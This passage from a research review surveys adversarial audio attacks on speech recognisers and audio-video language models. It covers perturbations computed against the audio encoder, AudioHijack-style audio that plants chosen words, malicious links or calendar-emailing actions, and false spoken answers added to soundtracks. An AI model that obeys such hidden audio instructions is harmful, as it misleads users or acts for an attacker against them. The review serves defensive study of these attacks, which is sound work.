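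In the resampling test, Yuan and colleagues lowered the sampling rate below what the recogniser expected, for example from 8,000 samples a second to 5,600, which removed part of the frequency range that the perturbation occupied. The recogniser still recognised ordinary spoken commands 91% of the time. By contrast, a good resampler should leave most of a perturbation computed for Whisper intact when it converts a video's soundtrack from 48,000 samples a second to Whisper's 16,000, because the perturbation already lies below 8 kHz.

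Mixing can also break an attack by changing the sounds in the song that the perturbation depends on. When Yuan and colleagues subtracted the original song from an altered one and played only the difference, the recogniser didn't find the command. A perturbation computed for the original mix may therefore fail if an editor later lowers the music or adds a voice-over. One hardened for loudspeaker playback has a better chance of surviving. Songs prepared this way still worked when the researchers added noise 15 dB below the music, while those prepared for direct input almost always failed.

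When a camera records a loudspeaker, for instance at a public event, an attack has to work after being played through the air. The meeting room used by Yuan and colleagues and the simulated rooms used by Qin and colleagues are fairly simple cases. *Imperio* (2019) reports targeted attacks on Kaldi that worked in real rooms the attacker knew nothing about, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. A loudspeaker test is stricter than most video attacks require, because the attacker can alter a file and upload it without playing it aloud.

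### Why ultrasonic attacks don't work in a file

Some of the best-known attacks on voice assistants use ultrasound, which people can't hear. The attacker shifts a spoken command to frequencies above 20 kHz and plays it near a phone. A microphone's output isn't perfectly proportional to air pressure, and this slight distortion recreates the command at ordinary speech frequencies inside the device, so the recogniser receives a normal voice. The 2017 DolphinAttack, which both Schönherr and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues describe, worked this way.

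An uploaded file doesn't pass through a microphone again, so if someone adds the ultrasonic signal to its soundtrack, nothing in the software distorts it back into speech. The resampling step before Whisper filters the signal out.

An attacker could still aim ultrasound at the camera while someone is filming. But the microphone would record the command at audible frequencies, so anyone who played the video could hear it, and ultrasound would lose its main advantage. The attack also depends on the hardware. Schönherr and colleagues point out that the signal has to suit a particular microphone, and Yuan and colleagues mention that the iPhone 6 Plus's microphone suppresses it.

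### Recognisers the attacker can't inspect

The parameters of a commercial recogniser are secret, so someone attacking a video service that uses one has to compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. Targeted attacks rarely transfer. Yuan and colleagues tried several of their songs on DeepSpeech, which recognised none of the commands. Xie and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers. Even two sizes of Whisper needed different muting segments.

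The iFLYTEK results from 2018 are an exception. Besides the phone app, Yuan and colleagues tested iFLYREC, the company's online service for transcribing audio files, which is closer to how an AI system handles an uploaded video. They had computed the songs on Kaldi, without knowing anything about iFLYTEK's models. Both products recognised "open the door" and "good night" perfectly. For "airplane mode on", iFLYREC scored 66%, probably two of the three words, and the phone app scored zero. The test covered only three short commands, and the researchers couldn't explain the transfer without access to the models. The perturbations were also the loud kind made for playing through loudspeakers.

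According to *DUAP* (2026), more recent methods have also succeeded against commercial recognisers, some without access to the model's internal calculations. The paper's summary doesn't give success rates or name the products. It also describes untargeted universal perturbations that transfer robustly when the attacker computes them on several substitute models together. This fits the pattern in the other experiments, where an attacker without access to the recogniser has a better chance of spoiling a transcript than of choosing its wording.

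Services built on open recognisers are more exposed. If an attacker learns or guesses that a video tool runs a particular version of Whisper, they can download its parameters, compute the perturbation and test it before uploading anything. They may still not know how the service compresses the sound, divides it into windows or filters out stretches without speech.

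## Computed attacks on models that take in audio directly

An attack on an audio-native model changes the numbers that the audio encoder passes to the language model. The model answers without first writing a transcript, so the user has no false transcript to check against the recording.

An attacker also has more parts of the system to aim at. A model that takes in a whole video gives each possible answer a probability that depends on three inputs:

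P(answer | sound + d, frames, question)

The attacker chooses only the audio perturbation d. The frames still show what happened, and the attacker may not know what the model will be asked. The attack can target the audio encoder, because all of the model's information about the sound passes through it. It can also target attention, the model's weighting of its inputs. If weight shifts from the frames to the altered sound, the model may be wrong about something plainly visible in the frames.

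### One sound for every video

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that process sound and video together, and altered only the sound. The version they published in July covers four models. Their January preprint, *SOUNDBREAK*, gives detailed results for three: VideoLLaMA2, which dates from 2024, and the newer Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. The researchers left the frames and the question unchanged and trained a single ten-second sound on many clips at once, repeating it through longer soundtracks. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts:

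attack success rate = right answers that the attack turns wrong / answers that were right without it

They tried six objectives. The most direct lowers the probability of the right answer. Another acts on the encoder. If a is the encoder's list of numbers for the clean sound and b its list for the altered one, the attack lowers their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Three more objectives act on attention, and the last acts on the numbers inside the language model's layers. A seventh perturbation combined all six.

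The table shows the results for VideoLLaMA2 on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. The right-hand column gives the perturbation's power as a multiple of the soundtrack's, calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios.

| Aim of the perturbation | Attack success rate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Relative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the right answer less probable | 10.27% | −11.48 dB | 14.1 |
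| Change the encoder's description of the sound | 89.12% | −1.77 dB | 1.5 |
| Reduce attention to the frames | 18.72% | −1.02 dB | 1.3 |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.21% | 0.33 dB | 0.9 |
| Scramble attention | 17.24% | 0.05 dB | 1.0 |
| Change the language model's internal states | 15.13% | 0.56 dB | 0.9 |
| All six together | 96.03% | −6.23 dB | 4.2 |

Without an attack, VideoLLaMA2 answered 95.6% of the questions correctly. The encoder perturbation cut this to 11%, and the combined perturbation cut it to 3.9%. Random guessing among a few options would do better than 3.9%, so the combined perturbation did more than deprive the model of information. VideoLLaMA2's average confidence in its answers fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, so a user who saw that score would have little warning that the answers were wrong.

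The encoder looks like the weakest point, although the ranking depends partly on training time. All the perturbations in the table were trained for the same number of passes through the data. The direct objective has the lowest success rate in the table, but its rate rose above 80% with much longer training on a few thousand examples.

Perturbations trained on one kind of video were much less effective on another. The combined perturbation, trained on AVQA, changed only 13.80% of the right answers about musical performances. An encoder perturbation trained on the performances changed 89.07% of the right answers about them, but only 2.30% on AVQA. A third collection, AVSD, seems to be an exception. The model describes its home videos in free text, and a language model judges whether each description is correct. The combined perturbation turned 59.48% of the "correct" verdicts into "incorrect",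 but even the least effective perturbation turned 41.53%, so free-text descriptions may be easy to disturb.

Hussain and colleagues conclude that the attacks transfer poorly between models, but their main test is weak evidence for this because the attack rarely worked even on the model it was computed on. They used the direct objective, which succeeded 10.27% of the time on VideoLLaMA2, 4.61% on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.62% on Qwen 3 Omni. When they computed perturbations on the Qwen models themselves, with full access, the success rates were only 5.10% and 4.40%.

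The encoder measurements are better evidence. A perturbation computed for VideoLLaMA2's encoder lowered the similarity to 0.50 on that encoder, but only to 0.62 or higher on three others. Even a perturbation computed for Qwen 3 Omni's encoder left the similarity there at 0.93. The high success rates come from VideoLLaMA2, and the Qwen results give no reason to assume that newer models are equally vulnerable.

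### What counts as low distortion

Hussain and colleagues report that attacks can succeed at low distortion, by which they mean a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 0 dB and a score of at most 0.08 on LPIPS. LPIPS is a measure of how different two pictures look, which the researchers applied to spectrograms. In the preprint, the 96% success rate and the low distortion belong to different perturbations. The encoder perturbation has an LPIPS of 0.08 but misses the other threshold:

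power of perturbation / power of soundtrack = 10^(1.77/10) ≈ 1.5

The combined perturbation meets neither condition, with an LPIPS of 0.14 and over four times the soundtrack's power. Only three of the seven meet both, and the best of those succeeded 56.21% of the time.

A perturbation at 0 dB isn't quiet either. When Yuan and colleagues hid commands in songs at slightly better signal-to-noise ratios, about 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal. Hussain and colleagues ran no listening test, and the similarity score they used, which compares pictures of sound, is a poor substitute. Viewers would very probably hear the encoder perturbation, although they might take it for a bad recording. An archive that an AI system indexes automatically may have no human listeners to notice it.

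The table contains some evidence that plain noise this loud would not have done the same damage to VideoLLaMA2. The direct perturbation had about nine times the power of the encoder perturbation but changed far fewer answers, so loudness alone can't account for the model's mistakes. Loudness does seem to account for the mistakes of Whisper large-v2, which the researchers also tested, although they had not computed the perturbations for it. The two perturbations that distorted the sound heavily had success rates of 98.20% and 97.38% on Whisper, judged by word error rate, while the subtler attention perturbations had little effect.

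All the preprint's tests added the perturbation directly to the audio data, without lossy compression, so they don't show how uploading a video would affect the attacks. The July version adds simulated room echo and reports that the attacks remain effective. Most of the test questions concern scenes, objects and music, and the attacker can't control which wrong answer the model gives. Such a perturbation could cause a wrong answer about the press-conference clip, but it couldn't reliably make the model claim that the minister had called the bridge safe.

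### Planting words in the model's response

Chen and colleagues attempted that harder task with AudioHijack, the attack that disguises a perturbation as reverberation. Their attacker is a third party who can alter a recording but doesn't know what the user will ask. The user might upload an online video and ask for a summary, for example. The altered sound leads the model to write the attacker's chosen words in its response, and the model then treats them as if the user had asked for them.

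The attacker solves the usual optimisation problem of making a chosen text probable, but averages over many possible questions instead of relying on one. On Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, sounds computed for a single question worked on other questions 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the behaviour the attacker wanted. Sounds computed for many questions worked more than 77% of the time.

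Chen and colleagues tested 13 models whose parameters they had. They tested each of ten target responses on 100 new questions per model, for 13,000 trials in all. The targets included refusing the user's request, claiming to hear nothing, stating a falsehood and giving out a malicious link. In further tests, they tried to make three models that can operate other software run a web search, download a file or email the user's calendar to the attacker. An attack counted as successful if the model showed the intended behaviour. Three other language models judged the written responses, and in the software tasks the command also had to run correctly. The average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the behaviour.

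SpeechGPT was the most resistant model, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. It represents sound with only 1,000 audio tokens, while two comparable models have more than 16,300. The researchers think the small vocabulary prevents the attacker from adjusting the audio finely enough. Voxtral-Mini also did better than average on the calendar task, where the attack succeeded 59% of the time, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Two other models sometimes corrected a planted falsehood later in the conversation.

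A video's length may affect an attack's success more than the choice of model does. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds within longer recordings to try to make Gemma-3n, a small model from Google, behave as if it couldn't hear. This worked 97% of the time in one-minute recordings and 58% in ten-minute ones. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recordings, or 5% of their length, raised the rate to 89%. The tests used sound without pictures, so it's unclear whether frames that contradict the planted words would weaken the effect.

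The perturbations are much fainter than those in SoundBreak. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 28.6 and 30.1 dB, so the added sound had roughly a thousandth of the recording's power. However, Chen and colleagues measured this against a copy of the original with natural echo already added, so the ratio doesn't count that echo as added sound. A viewer would have no reason to find the echo strange in a clip filmed outside a large building, but it might stand out in a podcast recorded in a padded studio.

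Chen and colleagues also attacked three commercial voice agents through the companies' online services. Two were hosted versions of models they had already attacked on their own computers, Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft Azure and Voxtral-Mini at Mistral AI. The third was Voxtral-Small, a larger relative of Voxtral-Mini with the same audio encoder. Attacks that planted falsehoods succeeded 83% of the time on Phi-4-Multimodal, 55% on Voxtral-Mini and 37% on Voxtral-Small. Attacks that planted a malicious link, which must be exactly right to work, succeeded in only 14% of trials on Voxtral-Small.

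These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on their own copy of the model. An attacker could select recordings the same way, by testing many in private and publishing the best one. The results show that running a model behind an online service gives a company little protection if the same model, or a closely related one, is free to download.

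### Noise played through the air

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on one model, Qwen2-Audio, using sound played through a loudspeaker. The researchers had full access to the model's parameters. They computed short noises, containing no speech, that were meant to make the model write commands such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X".

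When the researchers fed the noise directly into Qwen2-Audio, the model wrote the exact command every time, for three commands and four combinations of length and loudness. Each 100% rate is based on ten responses. The model had no calendar or bank account to operate, so the experiment shows only that it wrote the commands, not that they would have been carried out.

To test the attack through air, they played a four-second noise on a laptop, recorded it with an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noises computed without allowing for the frequencies lost in this process never worked. One that allowed for them worked in seven of ten responses, and one that also allowed for background noise worked in all ten.

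The paper doesn't give the distance between the laptop and the phone or describe the room, and it reports no listening test. The noise could reach a tenth of the maximum amplitude an audio file can hold, and no speech covered it, so a person nearby might well have noticed a burst of hiss. The recorded version failed at every altered sampling rate the researchers tried, whereas the original file still worked when the rate was raised or lowered by 20%. An uploaded video may go through several such changes.

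In a second experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues mixed computed noise with speech to cause errors in Qwen2-Audio's transcripts. They scored each transcript against the one the model produced from the clean clip. At the louder of two levels, the word error rate was 55% with the computed noise and 21% with random noise of similar strength. They also measured perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to its own words. Perplexity was higher than in 99% of the clean clips for 62.75% of the clips with computed noise and 17.15% of those with random noise.

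The effect persisted when the audio was played through the laptop. In one recording, a sentence about an old man who had lost two friends became a garbled remark about dating older women. Telling Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise made little difference. Its perplexity rose under attack, whereas VideoLLaMA2 gave wrong answers with nearly its usual confidence. A warning based on a model's uncertainty might therefore detect this attack but miss the one in SoundBreak.

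Results from one laptop and one phone are limited evidence for claims about public spaces. In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) argue that such risks are poorly understood partly because digital attack experiments are difficult to move into the physical world, which has led researchers to simplify the acoustics.

### Sound too low to hear

Most attacks hide a signal among audible sounds. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead added a signal between 5 and 20 Hz, below the usual limit of human hearing. Unlike ultrasound, sound this low can pass through a resampler, so it can stay in an uploaded file.

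The researchers call the attack Intermittent Low-Frequency Lockout because its signal switches on and off. They built the signal once, with Qwen2.5-Omni as a guide, and used it unchanged on that model and five others. Two of the five were closed models, OpenAI's GPT-audio-mini and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The attack is untargeted, so it can only make answers worse.

Its largest effect, a loss of 67 percentage points, comes from a single model on a single task. StepAudio2 Mini named the emotion in a speaker's voice correctly for 75% of 100 clips, and for 8% with the added signal. Ordinary random noise of equal energy brought it down to 12%. On 300 general questions about speech, music and other sounds, the losses were between 11 and 15 points for all six models:

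| Model | Clean sound | Low-frequency signal | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.3% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 74.7% | 59.3% | 57.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 71.7% | 60.3% | 61.0% |
| StepAudio2 Mini | 70.0% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-audio-mini | 61.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.7% | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the damage done by their signal and that done by random noise or recordings of everyday noise. The signal's elaborate construction therefore adds little damage on these questions. The attack would be worrying if it did as much harm as audible noise without being heard, so the case for concern depends mostly on the listening test.

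In that test, 112 students rated how noticeable the noise was on a scale from 1 (imperceptible) to 7. The altered recordings averaged 1.33 and the clean ones 1.17, while every other kind of interference scored at least 3.75. The students listened through headphones or ordinary loudspeakers, which may hardly reproduce sounds below 20 Hz, so some may have rated playback that lacked most of the added signal.

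Whether this undermines the result depends on how the attack reaches the model. The listening test is fair for an altered video that someone uploads, because the signal doesn't need to come out of a loudspeaker and the viewers will have the same kind of headphones as the students. But Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who plays the signal into a room while somebody else is speaking. That would take special equipment powerful enough to produce such low frequencies, and the test can't show whether people in the room would hear or feel the signal.

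The researchers only simulated the microphone. Real phones can pick up sounds this low, but many weaken them before they reach any software. The paper also gives the signal's strength without a unit, so readers can't work out a signal-to-noise ratio or judge how powerful the source would have to be.

It's not clear why the signal works. One cycle of a 20 Hz wave takes 50 milliseconds, twice as long as the slices of sound that Whisper's software analyses. In a model with a similar front end, each slice would contain only part of a cycle, which might smear energy into neighbouring frequency bands. Zhang and colleagues don't fully explain the effect, but their measurements inside a model show that the share of attention going to the sound fell from 0.077 to 0.053 in the emotion task. AudioHijack instead draws attention towards the altered sound, which fits its different aim. An attacker may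 be able to spoil an answer just by making the model use the recording less, but planting words requires the model to rely on it.

The same experiments also tested older attacks on models they weren't made for. Raina and colleagues' muting segment lowered accuracy on the general questions by no more than four points on any of the six models. Some of these models have an encoder modelled on Whisper's, but none has the Whisper decoder that the segment is meant to stop.

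### Access, audibility and closed models

The four attacks differ in what they require and what they achieve:

| Study | Access to the attacked model | Result the attacker gets | Evidence on audibility | Success beyond the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues | Full | Any wrong answer | No listening test; the two most effective perturbations are more powerful than the soundtrack | Low, but tested with a weak perturbation |
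| Chen and colleagues | Full | Chosen words or actions | About 29 dB, measured against a copy with echo | 14% to 98% on hosted copies and one close relative |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Full | Chosen words, or a worse transcript | No listening test | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | None, except to the model used as a guide | Any wrong answer | Listeners rated it close to clean sound | Similar losses on five other models |

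No single attack combines all the properties that would most worry an operator. Chen and colleagues could choose what the model said, but only if they had the parameters of that model or a closely related one. Zhang and colleagues needed no access to their target models but could not control the answers. Attacks on speech recognisers have the same trade-off.

GPT-audio-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the only closed models in these experiments, apart from hosted versions of downloadable ones. The low-frequency signal lowered their scores on the general questions by 11 and about 15 points, respectively. On the questions about speech, the signal lowered Gemini's accuracy from 79% to 53%, and random noise lowered it to 54%. Neither model had video frames to rely on instead, and no one tried to plant particular words in either case.

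SoundBreak is the only one of the four studies that used video, and the three models in its detailed results are all open. Commercial video assistants add further unknowns, such as whether they load the audio at all. If Gemini in its agentic mode answers a question from the transcript without loading the audio, a perturbation aimed at its audio encoder would have no effect, and an attacker would do better to target the speech recogniser that produced the transcript.

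## Experiments that add a false spoken sentence to a video

An attacker can also mislead an AI system without a computed perturbation, by adding an ordinary spoken sentence to the soundtrack. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, by Chen and Ghadiyaram, tests this on eight models that take in sound and frames together. They call the method "audio typography" because it resembles typographic attacks, which mislead vision models with words written on a picture. They published the study in April 2026, and the version they revised in October includes Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

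On difficult questions, the false sentence misled every model that could understand speech well. The cause is harder to establish, because a model might recognize the words in the soundtrack incorrectly, or it might recognize them all correctly and still rely on the false sentence. Better speech recognition would help only in the first case.

### A wrong answer read aloud

Chen and Ghadiyaram picked a wrong answer to each question at random and added a synthetic voice that announced it. They left the frames and the written question unchanged, and they needed no access to the models' parameters. On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions that require both sound and picture, the voice said "The answer is:" followed by the text of the wrong option, and repeated this throughout the clip. Their measure is:

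attack success rate = answers that match the planted option / all answers

This rate is above zero even without added speech, because a model that gets a question wrong sometimes happens to pick the wrong option the researchers chose. Each WorldSense question has three wrong options, so about a third of ordinary mistakes should match. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 30.73% of the questions wrong on the original videos, which predicts a rate of about 10.2%. The actual rate was 9.53%, and the effect of the voice is the increase above that baseline.

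*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) introduces the second benchmark, MMA-Bench. It has 658 short clips in which a visible object makes a sound. A model has to identify what is shown or what is heard, choosing from 49 classes. With so many wrong classes, accidental matches are rare, so the baseline is close to zero. The added voice made a clumsily worded claim such as "This is an object of cat."

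The table shows the share of answers that matched the planted option.

| Model | WorldSense, original → with added speech | MMA-Bench, visual questions with added speech | MMA-Bench, audio questions with added speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 14.35% → 61.39% | 5.17% | 11.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 17.67% → 60.57% | 24.27% | 34.93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.66% → 56.27% | 3.81% | 15.85% |
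| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.58% → 48.33% | 2.43% | 6.23% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.53% → 43.41% | 0.76% | 6.69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.03% → 32.18% | 0.15% | 1.67% |
| PandaGPT | 25.27% → 25.75% | 0.76% | 0.91% |

On WorldSense, the planted answers mostly replaced correct ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy fell from 69.27% to 37.22%, while its share of other wrong answers hardly changed (21.2% before, 19.4% after). On MMA-Bench's visual questions, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the planted answer for about one clip in 658.

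The two benchmarks differ in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters most. Seeing an object, such as a cat, is enough to answer a visual question in MMA-Bench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.11% of these right without added speech. It got only 67.13% right on WorldSense, so its answers there were probably less certain, and a confident voice could change them more easily. The added sentence on WorldSense also presented one option, word for word, as the answer to the test question, while the one on MMA-Bench only mentioned an object.

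The WorldSense results are close to a worst case because the attacker knows the question and the answer options in advance, which someone who uploads a video normally doesn't. The person who tampers with the press-conference clip could guess that users will ask about the bridge, but not how they will phrase the question. The AudioHijack perturbations worked on questions the attacker had not seen. Chen and Ghadiyaram leave added speech that can do the same to future research.

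### Noise, wording and writing on the screen

Any loud sound added to a soundtrack might make a model perform worse, so Chen and Ghadiyaram also added noise and unrelated speech. They then varied how strongly the voice suggested the planted answer. The next table gives the attack success rates on WorldSense.

| Added sound | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.00% | 15.62% |
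| Unrelated speech | 17.06% | 13.47% |
| The letter of the wrong option, as in "The answer is B" | 23.16% | 33.47% |
| The full text of the wrong option | 64.03% | 35.58% |
| A short sentence that GPT-4o-mini wrote to suggest the wrong option | 81.82% | 61.42% |

Noise and unrelated speech left the rate near its baseline and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the content of the added sentence matters far more than its presence. The most effective sentences had ten words or fewer. Adding the full option text planted 35.58% of answers for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in this test and 48.33% in the main experiment, so comparing figures within one test is safer than comparing them between the two.

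Other features of the added speech mattered less. Changing the synthetic speaker shifted Qwen2.5-Omni's rate on WorldSense by only about three points, and the sentence's position in the video made almost no difference. Repeating the sentence raised the rate, but a single reading already produced 44.04%.

On-screen text can strengthen the effect of a false voice. On MMA-Bench's audio questions, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the planted answer 34.93% of the time with speech alone, 46.17% with on-screen text alone and 83.43% with both. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rates were 6.69%, 12.21% and 17.71% respectively. But on visual questions, adding speech to the text didn't increase the rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash and slightly lowered it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the voice and the text named different wrong classes, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the text more often than the voice (57.59% versus 20.51% on visual questions).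 A false caption burned into the picture may therefore be a greater risk than a false voice, at least for this model.

Chen and Ghadiyaram also found that a spoken assurance of safety made Qwen2.5-Omni less likely to label both harmful and harmless videos as harmful.

### Speech that most listeners missed

At the volume used in the main experiments, the added voice was impossible to miss. Chen and Ghadiyaram therefore tested seven volumes to find out whether quieter speech still works. They asked 16 people to watch short videos, say whether a voice seemed to have been added, and report how much of it they understood. They also tested Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,385 WorldSense questions with quiet speech added in the same way.

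| Volume relative to the loudest version | Ratings in which people noticed a voice | Ratings in which they understood at least some words | Planted answers from Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 1/40 | 22.7% | 13.6% | 21.9% |
| 1/20 | 34.8% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 1/8 | 69.6% | 34.8% | 32.3% |
| Loudest | 100% | 100% | 54.7% |

At one fortieth of the full volume, the third quietest level in the study, people failed to notice the voice in 77.3% of ratings, and nobody understood every word. The share of planted answers still rose by 3.6 percentage points, or about 50 questions. The paper's introduction reports a larger increase, to 25.1%, for speech that most people miss, but that speech was twice as loud and went unnoticed in 65.2% of ratings.

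Both percentages for listeners are imprecise because each comes from only about 22 ratings. The study has 180 ratings in total, spread over the unchanged videos and seven volumes. The 77.3% is probably 17 ratings out of 22, which is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 90%. Listeners reported understanding some words more often at the lower of these two volumes than at the higher one, which is most likely chance.

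The study also tested the listeners and the model on different videos. A voice that is hard to notice in the listeners' clips might be easier or harder to notice in the model's WorldSense videos, many of which contain a lot of speech. The listeners knew they were listening for an added voice, so an ordinary viewer would probably miss it more often. The study makes it plausible that speech too faint for most viewers to notice can change a few answers, but the large effects need a voice that people can hear.

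### When sound and picture disagree

An added sentence usually contradicts something in the frames or the original soundtrack. Several research groups have created such contradictions more simply, by replacing a video's soundtrack with one from another video.

Besides its matching clips, MMA-Bench has 658 clips with a swapped soundtrack, such as a church bell with the sound of a dog barking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in naming the sound fell from 60.37% on matching clips to 24.95% on swapped ones, while its accuracy in naming what the picture showed barely changed, from 97.90% to 95.28%. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite named only 4.04% of the swapped sounds correctly. These models had apparently been guessing the sound from the picture. Qwen2.5-Omni named the original sound correctly more often when Chen, Chakka and colleagues replaced it with silence (54.39%) than when they left it in (46.60%).

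Gemini 3.7 Flash now gets 94.96% of the matching sounds right, so the older results may no longer describe the best models. But when the sound matches the video, a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the model used, and Chen and Ghadiyaram give no result for the swapped clips.

In these tests the models followed the picture over the sound, whereas on WorldSense they often followed the added voice over everything else. The most likely reason is that a spoken sentence can name one of the answers outright, while a bark has to compete with a clear image of a bell. Chen, Chakka and colleagues found that false writing has a similar effect. A false caption in the prompt cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on visual questions from 76.68% to 37.81%, a bigger loss than a swapped soundtrack caused. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) reports that audio-native models consistently favour written text when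 text and speech state contradictory facts.

Most open models are also poor at noticing when speech contradicts the picture. In *SVHalluc*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced the narration in half of a set of cooking videos with narration from another video, then asked models whether the speech described what was happening. Most open models were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because they tended to say yes even when the narrator described boiling noodles while someone on screen fried meat patties. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 93.10% of the time. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) found that all three versions of VideoLLaMA2 they tested scored near chance on a similar task, although some answered yes more readily than others.

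A model that can spot a contradiction when asked may still ignore it when the question is about something else. Gemini 2.5 Pro was explicitly asked to judge an entire unrelated narration. A user who asks whether the minister called the bridge safe isn't asking the model to check for a contradiction, and one false sentence in an otherwise genuine soundtrack is a much smaller mismatch.

Earlier models usually failed to flag a mismatch between sound and picture, even when the test rewarded it. In *AVTrustBench* (Chowdhury, Nag and colleagues, 2025), the right response to a fire engine that sounds like sea waves was to reject all the offered answers. GPT-4o, the best of 13 models, did so in 40.27% of cases for the easiest type of question and 18.76% for questions about timing. Confidence scores would be little help to a user either. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez,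 2026) reports that ten models kept a confidence of roughly 60% to 100% after the researchers had corrupted the video, audio and text together.

### Mishearing or misplaced trust

A model mishears when its internal representation of the sound is wrong, which can happen when the lips and voice don't match. People who hear "ba" while watching lips form "ga" often perceive a third syllable, an illusion called the McGurk effect. *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (2026) uses this illusion to compare human observers with AV-HuBERT, a speech recogniser that also reads lips. *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect* (2024) describes the same illusion in networks that were not trained to have it. The paper calls the effect "correct classification of incorrect encoding", meaning that the later stages of the network work properly but receive an encoding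 of a syllable that nobody spoke.

Audio typography doesn't fit that description well. The added voice doesn't belong to anyone on screen, and a model would be unlikely to pick the planted option so often without recognizing the planted words. PandaGPT's results support this. The voice raised its rate of picking the planted option on WorldSense by only half a point, which Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute to its weak understanding of speech. A model can't follow a sentence it can't make out, so PandaGPT's apparent resistance isn't evidence of good judgement.

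Unrelated speech did almost no damage, so the loud voice probably did not cause errors by drowning out dialogue that the model needed. A smaller test on 100 sound-classification clips supports this. The sentence "This is an audio recording" lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 55% to about 49%, whereas a sentence naming a wrong sound lowered it to 23%.

Chen and Ghadiyaram also put the planted answer into the written prompt, where no model could mishear it. On WorldSense, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the planted answer 46.56% of the time when it was written and 32.18% when it was spoken. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rates were 53.82% and 43.41%. Since both models gave the planted answer more often when it was written, poor hearing can't explain the failure. However, a prompt normally comes from the user, so relying on it is more reasonable than relying on a stray voice in a video.

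Other experiments have found that a model can contain information about a sound even when it gives the wrong answer. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues gave a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni videos with swapped soundtracks and asked it to describe what it saw and heard. Its descriptions of the sound scored 23% for accuracy, compared with 60% on ordinary videos. The researchers then converted the model's internal representation of the audio into words and found 61.4% of the actual sounds there. When they blocked access to the picture in the model's deeper layers, its descriptions of the sound improved, which suggests that the picture had overridden the sound.

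The 61.4% and the 23% aren't directly comparable, because a long list of decoded words has more chances to include the right sound than a finished description does. The study also used sound events rather than speech, and the misleading part was the picture rather than the audio. It still shows that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model failed to detect the sound. Zhang, Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about speech. The models they tested did well on speech or pictures alone and failed when they had to combine them.

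To see where an added sentence takes effect, Chen and Ghadiyaram converted Qwen2.5-Omni's internal state after each layer into a score for every answer option. They compared the scores with and without the added speech on 113 WorldSense questions:

shift = change in the planted option's score − average change in the other wrong options' scores

The shift stayed near zero in the early layers and became positive in the late ones. At layer 25, it was positive for 27 of the 28 questions that the model answered correctly both times. So the voice pushed the model towards the planted answer even when it didn't change the outcome, an effect that the attack success rate doesn't measure. The late onset fits a fault in weighing evidence, and *Instruction Anchor* (2026) likewise locates the choice between conflicting inputs mainly in deep attention layers. But early layers may hold the planted words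 in a form that this conversion can't read, so the test doesn't show when the model first took them in.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the models wrongly relied on the false sentence rather than misheard its words. They could still have made a different hearing error, recognising every word without detecting that the speaker wasn't part of the scene. None of these experiments tested for this, and Chen and Ghadiyaram acknowledge that their design doesn't separate speech perception, the combination of sound and picture, and instruction-following.

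A method from *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) could help narrow down the cause. The study tests models on speech that conflicts with text, then repeats the test with both in writing, so any difference in the results must come from the audio. Applied to audio typography, the second test would give a language model an accurate transcript of the altered soundtrack. If it chose the planted option just as often, the way the model processes sound would not be the cause. The result would also show operators of cascades how exposed their systems are, since a cascade reads such a transcript.

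### Belief or obedience

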